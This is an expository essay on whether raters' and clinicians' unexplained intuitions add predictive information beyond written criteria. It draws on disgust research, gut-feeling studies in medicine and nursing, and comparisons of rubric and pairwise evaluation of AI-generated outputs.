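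Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues reported in 2008 that incidental disgust does make people judge moral violations more severely. In four experiments, they exposed participants to a foul-smelling spray, sat them at a filthy desk, had them recall a disgusting event or showed them a disgusting film clip. In three of the experiments, the effect appeared mainly in people who paid close attention to their bodily sensations. In 2011, Kendall Eskine and colleagues gave 57 students a bitter, sweet or neutral drink. Those given the bitter drink rated acts as more wrong by roughly one standard deviation, which is a very large effect for such a small intervention.

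Later work has mostly weakened these results. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found that disgust made moral judgments harsher by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would be harsher than a randomly chosen undisgusted one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect. The effect was largest when tastes or smells caused the disgust. Researchers also seemed to have published positive results more readily than negative ones, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to −0.01. Landy and Goodwin regard even the 0.11 as an upper limit, because many of the experiments had other flaws that could have produced a difference.

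Eric Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) then repeated Eskine's drink experiment in 11 studies with a total of 1,137 participants. The pooled effects were smaller than in the original, some went in the opposite direction, and all the 95% confidence intervals included zero. In one additional analysis, they found harsher ratings after the bitter drink than after the neutral one, but found no such difference between the bitter and sweet drinks. The replication didn't directly test the smells and dirty desks that Schnall and colleagues used.

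Whether disgust makes moral judgments harsher isn't quite settled. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) reports two newer meta-analyses, one of which supported the idea that it does. The other found, from 78 results, that moral violations make people feel disgusted, with an effect of 0.55. Disgust can therefore result from a moral judgment without doing much to cause it. The responses of Royzman's 53 students fit this picture, since their doubts about the relationship predicted their disapproval, while their disgust at the story added no significant predictive power once the researchers controlled for those doubts. With so few students, though, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect of disgust.

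The shrinking effect removes one reason to dismiss raters' discomfort, since a smell in the office seems unlikely to make them judge a harmless answer offensive. But their discomfort could still come from prejudices about dialects or groups, which concern the item itself and last much longer than a smell.

### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene objects to moral intuition more selectively. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, describe moral judgment as the product of more than one mental system. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene compares these systems to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and work well in the situations their designers planned for, while manual mode is slow but can handle any situation if the photographer knows how to use it.

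Greene's argument has three steps:

1. Automatic moral reactions can become good guides only through trial and error, which may occur in human evolution, in a culture or in one person's life.
2. Some problems are too new for any of these to have happened.
3. A gut reaction that gave the right answer to such a problem would be a lucky accident, so people should rely more on deliberate reasoning there.

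Greene calls this the "No Cognitive Miracles Principle" and suggests that new technology and persistent moral disagreement are both signs that a problem is unfamiliar.

Greene uses the man on the bridge as an example of an automatic reaction that responds to the wrong thing. In one set of experiments, 31% of participants approved of pushing him off by hand to save five people, but 63% approved of using a distant switch to drop him through a trapdoor. He dies either way, and Greene doubts that the use of physical force should matter so much.

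The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that this kind of argument uses intuition to discredit intuition. No experiment can show that pushing is morally irrelevant, so Greene has to judge that it is, and that judgment looks like another intuition. Railton, and Woodward and Allman, would also dispute how rigid Greene's automatic settings are, since they think people's intuitions keep changing with experience and can combine old lessons in new ways. Greene's first step allows for personal experience, so part of this disagreement is about how far such experience generalises.

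Deliberate reasoning also has difficulty with new problems. A team writing guidelines for a new kind of AI system must predict which outputs will do damage, but like the raters, it lacks experience with such systems. Reasoning lets its members use statistics and criticise each other's assumptions, but it can't supply facts that nobody has collected.

It is also hard to say which problems are new. A chatbot that flatters a user into a bad investment is new technology, but most adults have experienced flattery before, so by Greene's standard a rater's unease about it might deserve some trust. The same rater's reaction to a chatbot that imitates a user's dead mother deserves less, because hardly anyone has seen how that turns out.

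### When to trust an intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein spent his studying firefighters, nurses and others whose intuitions save lives. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out where they disagreed and found that they mostly didn't. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition:

- The environment must be regular enough for cues that a person can perceive to predict what happens later.
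- The person must have had enough practice, with feedback that is quick and clear, to learn those regularities.

Kahneman and Klein argue that intuitions are likely to be skilled when the environment is regular and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. A regular environment can still involve chance. Poker players can't know the next card, but the odds are stable and a good player can learn them. Chess masters and livestock judges meet both conditions, while people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts generally don't. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence doesn't show that an intuition is reliable, because people can feel equally sure in either kind of environment. They also note that an expert may be skilled at one part of a job and not at another. Neither condition requires the person to be able to explain the intuition.

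Raters partly meet the first condition. Threats and confidence tricks have recognisable features that have stayed much the same for generations, but the signs of a subtle fault in an AI model may last only until the developer releases the next version, perhaps a few months later.

Most rating projects fail the second condition, because they tell raters whether they matched the guidelines or other raters, but seldom whether a user came to harm. A calculation shows what this kind of feedback might teach. In the earlier invented example, a rater felt uneasy about 20 of 50 outputs with hidden problems and 398 of 9,950 sound ones. Suppose that the project confirms a flag only if at least two of three other raters also flagged the output. Suppose too that those raters are equally perceptive and react independently. For an output with a hidden problem, the chance of confirmation is:

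$$3(0.4)^2(0.6) + (0.4)^3 = 0.352$$

The project would therefore confirm about seven of the rater's 20 correct flags and about two of the 398 false alarms. This feedback has some value, since seven of the nine confirmed flags would be right. But the project would mark the other 409 flags as mistakes, including 13 correct ones, and the easiest lesson for the rater to learn from that is to stop flagging. If the raters shared a prejudice, their reactions would not be independent, and they would confirm one another's false alarms much more often.

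Feedback can also mislead when the judge helps to produce the outcome. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to spot patients about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Similarly, if a rater's labels help determine the "correct" answers, the rater could seem accurate partly because they are being checked against their own labels.

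Developers could give raters better feedback by following up on what happened to users. If a developer did this only for flagged outputs, raters would learn about their false alarms but never about the problems they had missed. In the invented example, 30 of the 9,582 unflagged outputs had a hidden problem, so the developer would have to follow up on about 320 on average to find one miss. That is a lot of work, but without it raters can't learn to notice what they overlook.

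When people have a reliable skill they can't explain, someone else can sometimes find the reasons behind their judgments. Professional chick sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into males and females, are philosophers' favourite example of people who are right without knowing how. In 1987, the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar worked out from an expert which part of the chick to look at and what shape to look for, and wrote short instructions. After reading these, novices correctly sexed 84% of the chicks in a set of photographs, about as many as the professionals did.

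## Unexplained alarm tested against outcomes in medicine

Doctors sometimes feel that a patient is seriously ill although nothing in the examination explains why. Researchers can record that feeling along with the signs of illness on a checklist, then compare both with the eventual diagnosis. Studies of raters almost never record intuitions, checklist results and outcomes together, so medicine offers the best available test of whether unexplained alarm predicts anything that a checklist misses.

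In *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice* (2009), Stolper, van Bokhoven and colleagues asked 28 Dutch general practitioners (GPs) to discuss how they reach diagnoses. The GPs described a "sense of alarm", in which they feel, without objective grounds, that something is wrong and want to act before serious harm results. They also described a "sense of reassurance", in which they feel sure how to proceed even without a clear diagnosis. Alarm usually arose when a patient didn't match what the GP expected of that person or disease. The GPs admitted that sympathy, dislike and guilt about past cases could interfere, and one said that being angry with a patient stopped the gut feeling from working.

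### Children who seemed only mildly ill

The most favourable result comes from *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012), which followed 3,890 children in Flanders who had recently fallen ill. At the end of each consultation, before any test results arrived, the doctor recorded two judgments. The "clinical impression" was whether the illness seemed serious given the child's history, appearance and examination. The "gut feeling" was an intuitive sense that something was wrong, even if the doctor was unsure why. A panel that did not know the doctors' answers later established which children had spent at least 24 hours in hospital with a serious infection, such as pneumonia or meningitis.

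The doctors' clinical impression was reassuring for 3,369 of the children:

| | Serious infection | No serious infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling | 2 | 44 | 46 |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 | 3,323 |
| Total | 6 | 3,363 | 3,369 |

Acting on every gut feeling might have prevented doctors from missing two of the six infections, but it would also have raised 44 false alarms. Only about 4% of the alarms were right, but the likelihood ratio was 25.5. With just six infections, that ratio is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 82), and it would have halved if one of the two alarmed doctors had felt at ease. Even a ratio of 7.9 would be a strong signal, though.

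The doctors didn't always act on their alarm. Nine children in the study had a serious infection but did not get a referral at the first visit. The doctor had felt that something was wrong with four of them.

Van den Bruel and colleagues also looked for what prompted gut feelings that arose despite a reassuring clinical impression. The odds of a gut feeling were 36 times higher when a parent said that this illness was different from earlier ones. Convulsions, weight loss and a child who didn't laugh also made one more likely. Much of the "inexplicable" alarm therefore had identifiable sources. Parents know how their child normally behaves when ill, and the doctors were probably responding to that knowledge. The researchers had told the doctors beforehand that a gut feeling might come from an unusually anxious mother, which may have strengthened the link between parents' concern and gut feelings.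 All the recorded features together accounted for only about a third of the variation in gut feelings. The rest could be noise or cues that nobody has identified.

The study compared gut feeling with the doctor's own overall impression, not with a checklist. A doctor whose impression was reassuring may have missed a sign that a checklist would have caught, so the result doesn't show that gut feeling adds information beyond a good checklist.

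### Adding to a checklist or repeating it

A doctor's alarm can predict illness well without adding any information to a checklist. In an invented example, 2,000 of 10,000 coughing children wheeze, and 10% of the wheezing children and 1% of the others are later admitted to hospital. A doctor feels alarmed about 80% of the wheezing children and 10% of the others, but notices nothing else that helps predict which children will be admitted. Of the 2,400 children who alarm the doctor, 168 (7%) are admitted, compared with 112 (1.5%) of the other 7,600. Yet among the wheezing children, those who alarm the doctor are no more likely to be admitted than those who don't, and the same is true of the children without a wheeze. The alarm therefore doesn't improve the prediction if the checklist already records wheezing.

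Researchers can check for this with logistic regression, which predicts an outcome from several factors at once:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k + c\,g$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a hospital admission, each $x$ is a listed sign, and $g$ is 1 if the doctor felt alarmed and 0 if not. The odds ratio $e^c$ compares the odds of admission for children who alarmed the doctor and children who did not, given the same listed signs. If it is 1, the alarm adds nothing to the checklist's prediction. The further it rises above 1, the more the alarm adds.

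Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, ran this test on more than 8,000 children in England with coughs and respiratory infections. For 20% of the children, the doctors and nurses reported a gut feeling that something was wrong. Within 30 days, 1.8% of those children were admitted to hospital, compared with 0.7% of the rest, an odds ratio of 2.47. The ratio fell to 1.11 after the researchers adjusted for wheeze, recession (the chest wall sucking inwards with each breath), age, temperature and several other factors. The confidence interval was 0.65 to 1.89, so the gut feeling may have added a little information beyond those factors, or none.

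One objection is that this alarm was hardly unexplained, because the clinicians answered the question after filling in the signs on the same form. Turnbull and colleagues suspect that many took it to mean "is this child significantly ill?" The Flemish doctors reported a gut feeling about only 3% of children, so the English team also looked at the 3% of their own sample in whom the clinician had a gut feeling but rated the illness at 2 or less out of 10. The odds ratio for admission was 1.26, with an interval from 0.38 to 4.13. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful signal, but it is hard to reconcile with a signal as strong as the one in Flanders. The two studies measured different outcomes, though, and the English study counted any admission for a respiratory infection, including croup and viral wheeze.

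Treatment might also have hidden some of the alarm's value. Clinicians gave antibiotics to 82% of the children who worried them and 26% of the others, which may have kept some children out of hospital. Turnbull and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because two studies they cite, one of adults and one of children, found that antibiotics did not reduce admissions.

The English data also suggest that the clinicians gave the signs the wrong weights. Crackles in the chest were more strongly associated with a gut feeling than any other sign was, but unlike wheeze and recession, they did not independently predict admission. Meehl would have expected this, since people are often good at noticing relevant facts but worse than a formula at combining them.

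*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019) is a smaller hospital study of 162 feverish children in an emergency department in Riga. Doctors had a gut feeling about 23 of the 46 children with a serious bacterial infection and 19 of the 116 without one. The researchers call gut feeling "not significantly predictive", but its likelihood ratio was 3.1 (interval 1.9 to 5.1), so it did carry a weak signal. In 21 of the 23 correct alarms, the doctor had also recorded at least one "red flag" from a published list, such as drowsiness or shortness of breath, so a checklist would have drawn attention to nearly all of these children anyway. Gut feeling might still have helped doctors decide which children with red flags to worry about most, but the researchers didn't test that.

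In Riga, doctors' reassurance was more informative than their alarm. Only two of the 46 children they felt reassured about had a serious infection. Rating projects that ask raters about discomfort could also ask about reassurance.

Gut feeling may also work less well in hospitals. *The necessary shift from diagnostic to prognostic research* (Dinant, Buntinx and Butler, 2007) reports that GPs' gut feelings about 320 patients with chest pain predicted serious heart or lung disease in 82% of cases. When researchers repeated the study in a university hospital's emergency department, the feeling was much less informative, possibly because hospital staff test everyone immediately or because the young doctors who see new arrivals lack experience.

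Whether a doctor's alarm adds anything depends on what the checklist already covers. If it asks parents whether this illness is different from earlier ones, it will capture some of what gut feeling contributed in Flanders. With each extra year since qualifying, a doctor was about 5% less likely to report a gut feeling that conflicted with a reassuring impression. Van den Bruel and colleagues think this may be because the cues become part of ordinary assessment as doctors gain experience. Experienced doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than those of their juniors.

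A checklist can also include the feeling itself. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a four-item rule for ruling out serious infection in children: the doctor's gut feeling, breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5°C, and diarrhoea in a child aged between 1 and 2.5 years. At least one item is present in 97% of children with a serious infection, while 87% of other children have none. The doctor doesn't have to justify the gut feeling for it to count.

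### Cancer and other serious disease in adults

Cancer is harder for GPs to recognise because its early symptoms are often vague. *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) pooled four European studies. Doctors later diagnosed cancer in 6.3% of the patients about whom a GP had a gut feeling and 1.7% of the others. The pooled odds ratio was 4.24 (interval 2.26 to 7.94). A gut feeling is about as informative for cancer as weight loss is for lung cancer.

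Results varied considerably across the four studies, mainly because a Danish study found a ratio of only 1.94. Its patients were already on a fast-track pathway for suspected cancer, so their GPs had presumably been worried about most of them. Without this study, the pooled ratio rises to 5.43.

None of this shows that gut feelings add anything to a checklist. Some of the studies recorded "suspicion" of cancer, which a GP may be able to explain, and gut feelings about patients without symptoms were rare. Friedemann Smith and colleagues say it is still unclear whether a gut feeling based on known warning signs is more than recognition of those signs. Gut feelings also lead to testing. In a Norwegian study from the review, GPs investigated 89.5% of the patients who gave them a gut feeling and 30.6% of the others, so they had a better chance of detecting any cancer present in the first group.

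*Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* (Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues, 2022) did adjust for symptoms. In Spain, 155 GPs completed a standard questionnaire about their gut feelings after seeing 1,487 adults with a new complaint. They felt alarmed about 22% of these patients and reassured about 75%. Over the next two months, 64 of the 1,385 patients the researchers could assess were diagnosed with cancer or another serious disease. The GPs had felt alarmed about 59% of these 64 patients, and had not felt alarmed about 79% of the others. Of the patients who had alarmed their GP, 12% received such a diagnosis, while 98% of those who had not alarmed their GP did not. The 98% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because more than 95% of all the patients had no such diagnosis.

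The odds ratio for alarm was 5.6 before adjustment and 5.3 after the researchers accounted for age, sex, the type and length of the visit, and cancer-related symptoms. This suggests that alarm adds to a checklist, but the checklist was very crude and easy to improve on. It recorded only whether the patient had at least one symptom from a list that included cough, constipation and unusual pain, and about 60% of patients did. The symptoms were also chosen for cancer, while only nine of the 116 serious diagnoses made within six months were cancers. The English study was a much harder test because it recorded specific signs relevant to the illness in question.

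GPs who suspect cancer, like content raters, may have no accepted way to report a gut feeling. Some GPs in the review left their gut feelings out of referral letters, and others recalled specialists rejecting a referral for lack of clinical evidence when the patient turned out to have cancer. Denmark now accepts a GP's gut feeling as a reason to refer someone for cancer tests.

### Nurses' worry

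Hospitals' early warning tools often include nurses' worry as a formal trigger, so that a nurse can call for help when a patient's other signs look normal (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025, *When Nurses Worry*). *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a systematic review, found that nurses often described worry before vital signs changed. It also broke this worry down into 37 signs and symptoms, which suggests that much of it can be put into words. All the review's evidence was retrospective, and people who know that a patient collapsed may remember more worry than they felt.

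In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) avoided that problem by having nurses at an American hospital score their worry from 0 to 4 at the start of each shift and whenever it changed. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, the nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations, and reviewers who didn't know the scores confirmed 77% of them. A score of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8 for a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. However, the nurses could see the patients' vital signs, and the researchers could not separate intuition from conscious analysis. They compared the scores with published results for early warning systems rather than running such a system on the same patients. The nurses also nearly always called a doctor or other senior clinician when their worry rose, and those calls may have helped cause some of the transfers that the scores predicted.

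The CONCERN system infers nurses' worry from their behavior. When nurses are uneasy about a patient, they tend to check on the patient more often and at unusual times, and each check leaves an entry in the electronic record. They may also type comments, but *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* reports that colleagues rarely view them. CONCERN uses machine learning to turn the pattern of entries into an hourly risk score that the whole care team can see.

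In April 2025, Sarah Rossetti and colleagues published a year-long trial of CONCERN in *Nature Medicine*. They randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to use CONCERN or continue with usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports that, across about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients in the CONCERN units died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* page gives a 35.6% lower risk of death. The raw rates work out to a 42% reduction, so the published figure probably adjusts for differences between the units. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%, as one would expect if staff were acting on the warnings.

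This is the strongest evidence that a hospital can save lives by making nurses' concern visible, but it is weaker evidence about intuition. A nurse may check a patient more often for a reason that any colleague would recognise, and the comparison was with usual care, not with an equally well-designed display of vital signs. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* that training and the display's design may also have contributed.

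Wan and colleagues then tested whether how often nurses recorded observations could improve predictions based on a standard vital-sign score. They used records of 63,285 intensive-care patients from 208 US hospitals and tried to predict deaths and cardiac arrests at least 12 hours ahead from the score alone, from the recording frequency alone, and from both.

| Information used | Ranking accuracy | Share of flagged patients who deteriorated |
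|---|---|---|
| Vital-sign score | 0.67 | 12% |
| Frequency of nurses' records | 0.67 | 19% |
| Both | 0.71 | 26% |

Ranking accuracy is the chance that a patient who deteriorated gets a higher risk score than one who didn't, with 0.5 for guessing. Nurses' behaviour seems to add predictive information beyond the vital signs. Part of the gain may instead come from how the models were built, because the combined model fitted its weights to the data while the vital-sign score used fixed points and a fixed cut-off. Hospital rules may also require more frequent checks on sicker patients, whatever the nurse feels.

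### From patients to chatbot answers

The medical results bear most directly on harms that can be confirmed independently, such as an overdose after bad advice about a drug or savings lost to a scam, just as a blood culture can confirm sepsis whatever the doctor felt. They are much less informative about insults or disrespect. No laboratory test can show that a joke is demeaning, and people may disagree about whether it did any harm even when they know everything that happened afterwards.

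Doctors and nurses also learn the outcomes of far more of their cases than raters do. A GP may see the patient again or get a letter from the hospital, and a nurse may see a patient recover or collapse within hours. Turnbull and colleagues note that intuition becomes accurate only if the feedback is good, also one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. If professionals with this much feedback add only a little to a good checklist, we should expect less from raters, who get almost no feedback.

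Van den Bruel and colleagues cite research suggesting that gut feeling depends above all on knowing what is normal, and much less on knowing the rare disease. Raters may be better placed in this respect. A rater who has read thousands of chatbot answers may know very well what a normal one looks like, and could notice an odd one without ever having seen the harm it might do. Someone who can follow up the case would still need to find out whether the oddity matters.

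## Whether overall judgments contain what written criteria miss

Rating projects seldom have an independent test, like a blood culture in medicine, to check their raters against. Researchers therefore tend to ask the narrower question of whether a single verdict on a whole item contains information that scores on separate criteria leave out. If written criteria predicted overall judgments perfectly, discomfort that raters can't explain would add nothing to those judgments. In practice the criteria leave much of the variation in overall judgments unexplained, but that variation can come from taste, prejudice and a preference for long answers as well as from raters noticing something the criteria miss.

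### Lawyers comparing and scoring

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged answers that the language model Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to an opponent's brief. For each task, the model's instructions set six qualities, including depth, precision and completeness, to "excellent" for some answers, "good" for others and "intermediate" for the rest. The lawyers alternated between two methods from one task to the next, either scoring each answer with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task or picking the better answer in each pair.

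The comparisons recovered the intended order of quality far better than the rubrics did. For each task, the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgments, ranked the three quality levels and correlated that ranking with the intended one. The average correlation was 0.908 for paired comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores, where 1 means the right order every time and 0 means no relation. The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two answers and 4.7 minutes to score one answer by rubric.

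The gap between the two methods was much smaller for individual lawyers' judgments. A single comparison favoured the better answer 66.9% of the time, and a single pair of rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Pooling judgments widens the gap. Each pair of quality levels had about 17 comparisons per task. If 17 lawyers judge independently and each has a 66.9% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. If each has a 54.2% chance, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time.

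The rubrics failed mostly by not distinguishing between answers. When the researchers compared two answers of different quality on a single criterion, both got the same points about three-quarters of the time. In five rubrics they examined closely, 80% of the criteria concerned one of the six intended qualities, but most of those were about completeness. A rubric with more criteria for reasoning or nuance might have done better, so the result partly reflects these particular rubrics.

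Length is a more serious difficulty. In 99.3% of the original pairs, the better answer was also the longer one, so somebody who only counted words would have beaten the lawyers easily. To find out how much length mattered, the researchers replaced the weaker answer in 300 pairs with a new version that was longer than the excellent one, and asked lawyers who had judged the original pairs to choose again. They had picked the excellent answer 70.3% of the time and now did so only 43.7% of the time. A simple model splits the original advantage into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that doesn't:

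$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

An estimated 13.3 percentage points of the advantage over chance were associated with length and 7.0 with everything else, so length's share was about 66%. The estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for the share not associated with length runs from 6% to 57%. The length share also isn't purely a measure of bias, because a longer memo may cover more exceptions, and asking the model for a longer version of the weaker answer may have improved it.

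The advantage of comparisons doesn't clearly grow with lawyers' experience, though it should if comparisons did better because lawyers have expertise they can't put into words. Measured by the share of single judgments that were right, the advantage was 18.7 points among lawyers with four to seven years of practice and 5.0 points among those with 20 or more. Measured by correlation, the advantage was instead smallest among the least experienced lawyers, but they completed only 33 tasks between them.

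Some lawyers would keep rubrics even if comparisons are more accurate. In *SoK*, a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) accepts the result from *JudgmentBench* but argues that rubrics should remain the default where a decision has to be auditable. Nagl also reports that when 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 scripts from a German mock exam without a point scheme, the highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18.

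### Easier questions or missing criteria

People are generally better at comparing two things than at scoring one. *JudgmentBench* changed both the question and the criteria, so we can't tell from the lawyers' success with pairs which change mattered.

In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) kept written criteria but changed the format. They asked an AI judge to predict, in 3,785 cases, which of two computer programs people had preferred, or whether people had called it a tie.

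| How the AI judge decided | Matched the human choice |
|---|---|
| One overall comparison, without written criteria | 60.4% |
| Criteria scored for each program separately, then totalled | 55.0% |
| The same kind of criteria, applied to the two programs together | 61.8% |
| Full method, with guidance drawn from past human choices | 66.3% |

The judge did worse when it scored each program separately against the criteria than when it used no criteria, but it did better than both when it applied the criteria to the pair. The scoring format may therefore explain much of why rubrics did poorly in *JudgmentBench*. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of format, though, because the pairwise method also stopped adding up points. Instead, a final AI judge looked at both programs again, along with the verdict on each criterion, and decided which was better overall. Some of the improvement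 could come from bringing back an overall judgment.

To produce the guidance in the last row, a language model reviewed cases where the AI judge's verdicts had differed from people's and wrote down what people seemed to care about that the judge had missed or underrated. When Li and colleagues gave this guidance to the judge that used no criteria, its accuracy rose from 60.4% to 64.4%. Some of what people's overall judgments contain can evidently be put into words by studying the disagreements, even if nobody thought of it when writing the original criteria. A rating project could do the same with items that made its raters uneasy.

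These results concern an AI judge and preferences about code, so they can't establish how human raters would do with moral criteria. They do give reason to doubt that a rubric's failure proves the missing information can't be put into words.

### Measuring the articulability gap

A direct measurement of the articulability gap has to compare the best available written criteria with a model that learns from examples. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, attempted this on 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including mathematics, law, journalism and fiction. They didn't hire raters. They collected 317 million judgments that people had already made in the ordinary course of things, such as upvoting a story, accepting a paper or awarding a prize, and divided them into 42 prediction tasks. The method has four steps:

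1. **Collect criteria.** Software shows a language model some texts and what happened to them, and asks for criteria that would predict the outcome. The pool also draws on criteria that people wrote in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. An AI judge scores every text on each criterion, and another model learns to combine the scores into a prediction.
2. **Train a model on the texts.** This model sees the full text as well as the criterion scores, and learns from examples which texts people preferred. It can pick up patterns that nobody has described.
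3. **Remove spurious cues.** A story may get more votes because of the hour at which its author posted it. The researchers look for cues of this kind and strip them out or correct for them, since the trained model could otherwise exploit them and make the gap look too big.
4. **Estimate the criteria not yet found.** If the search for criteria stopped too early, the gap would again look too big, so the researchers estimate how much a longer search would have added.

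For the last step they borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If most of the animals in today's traps belong to known species, few species probably remain. The estimate of what the missing criteria are worth is:

$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

Here $G$ is how much the latest round of criteria improved the prediction, and $\mu$ is the share of criteria in that round that were new. As an invented example, if the latest round improved accuracy by 0.004 and one in five of its criteria was new, the criteria still missing would improve accuracy by about 0.004 × 0.2/0.8, or 0.001. The method assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first, so the estimate could leave out a rare but very important one. This limitation matters for unnamed harms, which are likely to be rare.

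The clearest worked case comes from a Reddit forum where people write short stories in response to prompts and readers vote on them. Going from eight criteria to 144 raised ranking accuracy from 0.607 to 0.665, where guessing would give 0.5, and the researchers estimate that further criteria would bring it to no more than 0.668. The model trained on the stories reached 0.792. Written criteria therefore account for this share of what can be predicted:

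$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} = \frac{0.165}{0.292} \approx 57\%$$

The other 43% is the articulability gap for story votes. Spangher and colleagues found that the gap persisted when they reworded the criteria, used stronger AI judges or combined the scores differently.

The existence of a gap is more certain than its exact size. The researchers put the unwritten share at 34% to 43%. They also report that correcting for 70 spurious cues lowered the trained model's accuracy by about 0.05, and estimate that correcting for more would bring it down towards 0.73. If these corrections lowered the trained model's accuracy to 0.73 but left the criteria's at 0.668, the written criteria would account for 73% and the unwritten share would fall to 27%.

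### What the unwritten part contains

Written criteria typically accounted for 85% or more of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism. In fiction, humour and academic peer review, they accounted for between 61% and 85%. For jokes, criteria such as a misdirection followed by a reveal accounted for about 85% of the predictable variation in votes, which was more than the researchers expected.

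Within each field, experts' choices were easier to put into words than crowds' choices, which is surprising if we think of the unwritten part as an expert's trained eye. For fiction, editors' and judges' lists of the best stories had no articulability gap, while readers' votes had the large gap worked out above. In peer review, criteria accounted for 64% of the predictable part of prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for later citations. The gap also tended to be wider when more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues connect this to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which consists of shared norms that change too often for anyone to write them down, though some of these norms could also be called fashion.

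Two people also read texts that had scored highly with the trained model but not on the criteria, 50 for each task, and described what they had in common. They mentioned clear writing, novelty and a twist or surprise at the end. People can name these qualities, but the AI judge apparently couldn't recognise them reliably from a written description. So the gap also includes reactions that people can explain. A rater who says "this feels stale" has given a reason, even if no written criterion for staleness works well. In the terms used for raters, much of the gap may be explained discomfort (or explained delight) that is hard to turn into a rule.

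The gap also doesn't distinguish insight from prejudice. If many readers looked down on stories in a certain dialect, and no criterion mentioned the dialect, a model trained on their votes could learn to predict that these stories would get fewer votes. Unless the search for spurious cues caught it, the prejudice would count as a shared preference that the criteria had missed. People who think guidelines remove mostly prejudice can therefore accept the measurement and still want the unwritten part removed.

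Moderators' removals of posts are the closest data in the collection to moral ratings. The researchers gathered about 399,000 texts from fiction and book forums and 180,000 from humour and similar forums, and recorded whether moderators had removed each one. A moderator decides whether a post is acceptable, much as a safety rater does, whereas an upvote shows only that a reader enjoyed the story. The overall figures for fiction and humour combine removals with votes and prizes, so they don't measure moderation alone.

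Even a separate figure for removals would be hard to interpret. Moderators remove posts for being off topic or wrongly formatted as well as for cruelty, and they usually work from written forum rules. A small gap might only mean that moderators follow their rules, while a large one might mean that they see trouble the rules don't cover, or that they enforce the rules unevenly in ways the trained model can learn. A written code can leave a lot open to judgment. In research cited by Spangher and colleagues, food-safety inspectors who applied the same code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but extra rules had not.

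### Selecting by criteria alone

A gap in prediction matters to developers if it changes which outputs they reward. Spangher and colleagues looked at groups of competing texts, such as several answers to the same question, from which people had chosen a winner. They compared the text ranked first by a model that used criteria alone with the text ranked first by a model trained on full texts. In 13 of 16 tasks, the trained model ranked the winner first more often. When the two models ranked different stories first, the trained model's top story was readers' favourite 1.5 times as often as the other model's. For citations of academic papers, the ratio was 4.4.

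The researchers then tested what happens when a developer selects AI-written texts by written criteria. For each prompt, they generated 18 responses with three language models, added the human-written ones, and ranked the whole pool with both the trained model and the criteria-only model. The response the trained model ranked highest was, on average, at about the 70th percentile of the criteria-only ranking, while the top response by criteria was at only about the 60th percentile of the trained model's ranking. Selecting by written criteria therefore lost more on unwritten preferences than selecting by the trained model lost on the written criteria.

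One prompt asked for a story about a necromancer. Of 22 stories, the criteria ranked a scene between a master and an apprentice first, with full marks for rising tension and a satisfying payoff but none for voice. The trained model ranked a quiet first-person account with no dialogue first, though it had full marks for voice and none for tension or payoff. Each ranking placed the other's top story around tenth.

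This is only suggestive evidence that optimising for a rubric loses what the rubric leaves out. Nobody asked people which of the generated stories they preferred, so both rankings could be wrong. The researchers also didn't train a language model on either ranking. They point out that part of the asymmetry comes from the design, because the trained model has information about how a story scores on the criteria, but the criteria-only model has no information about the rest of the story.

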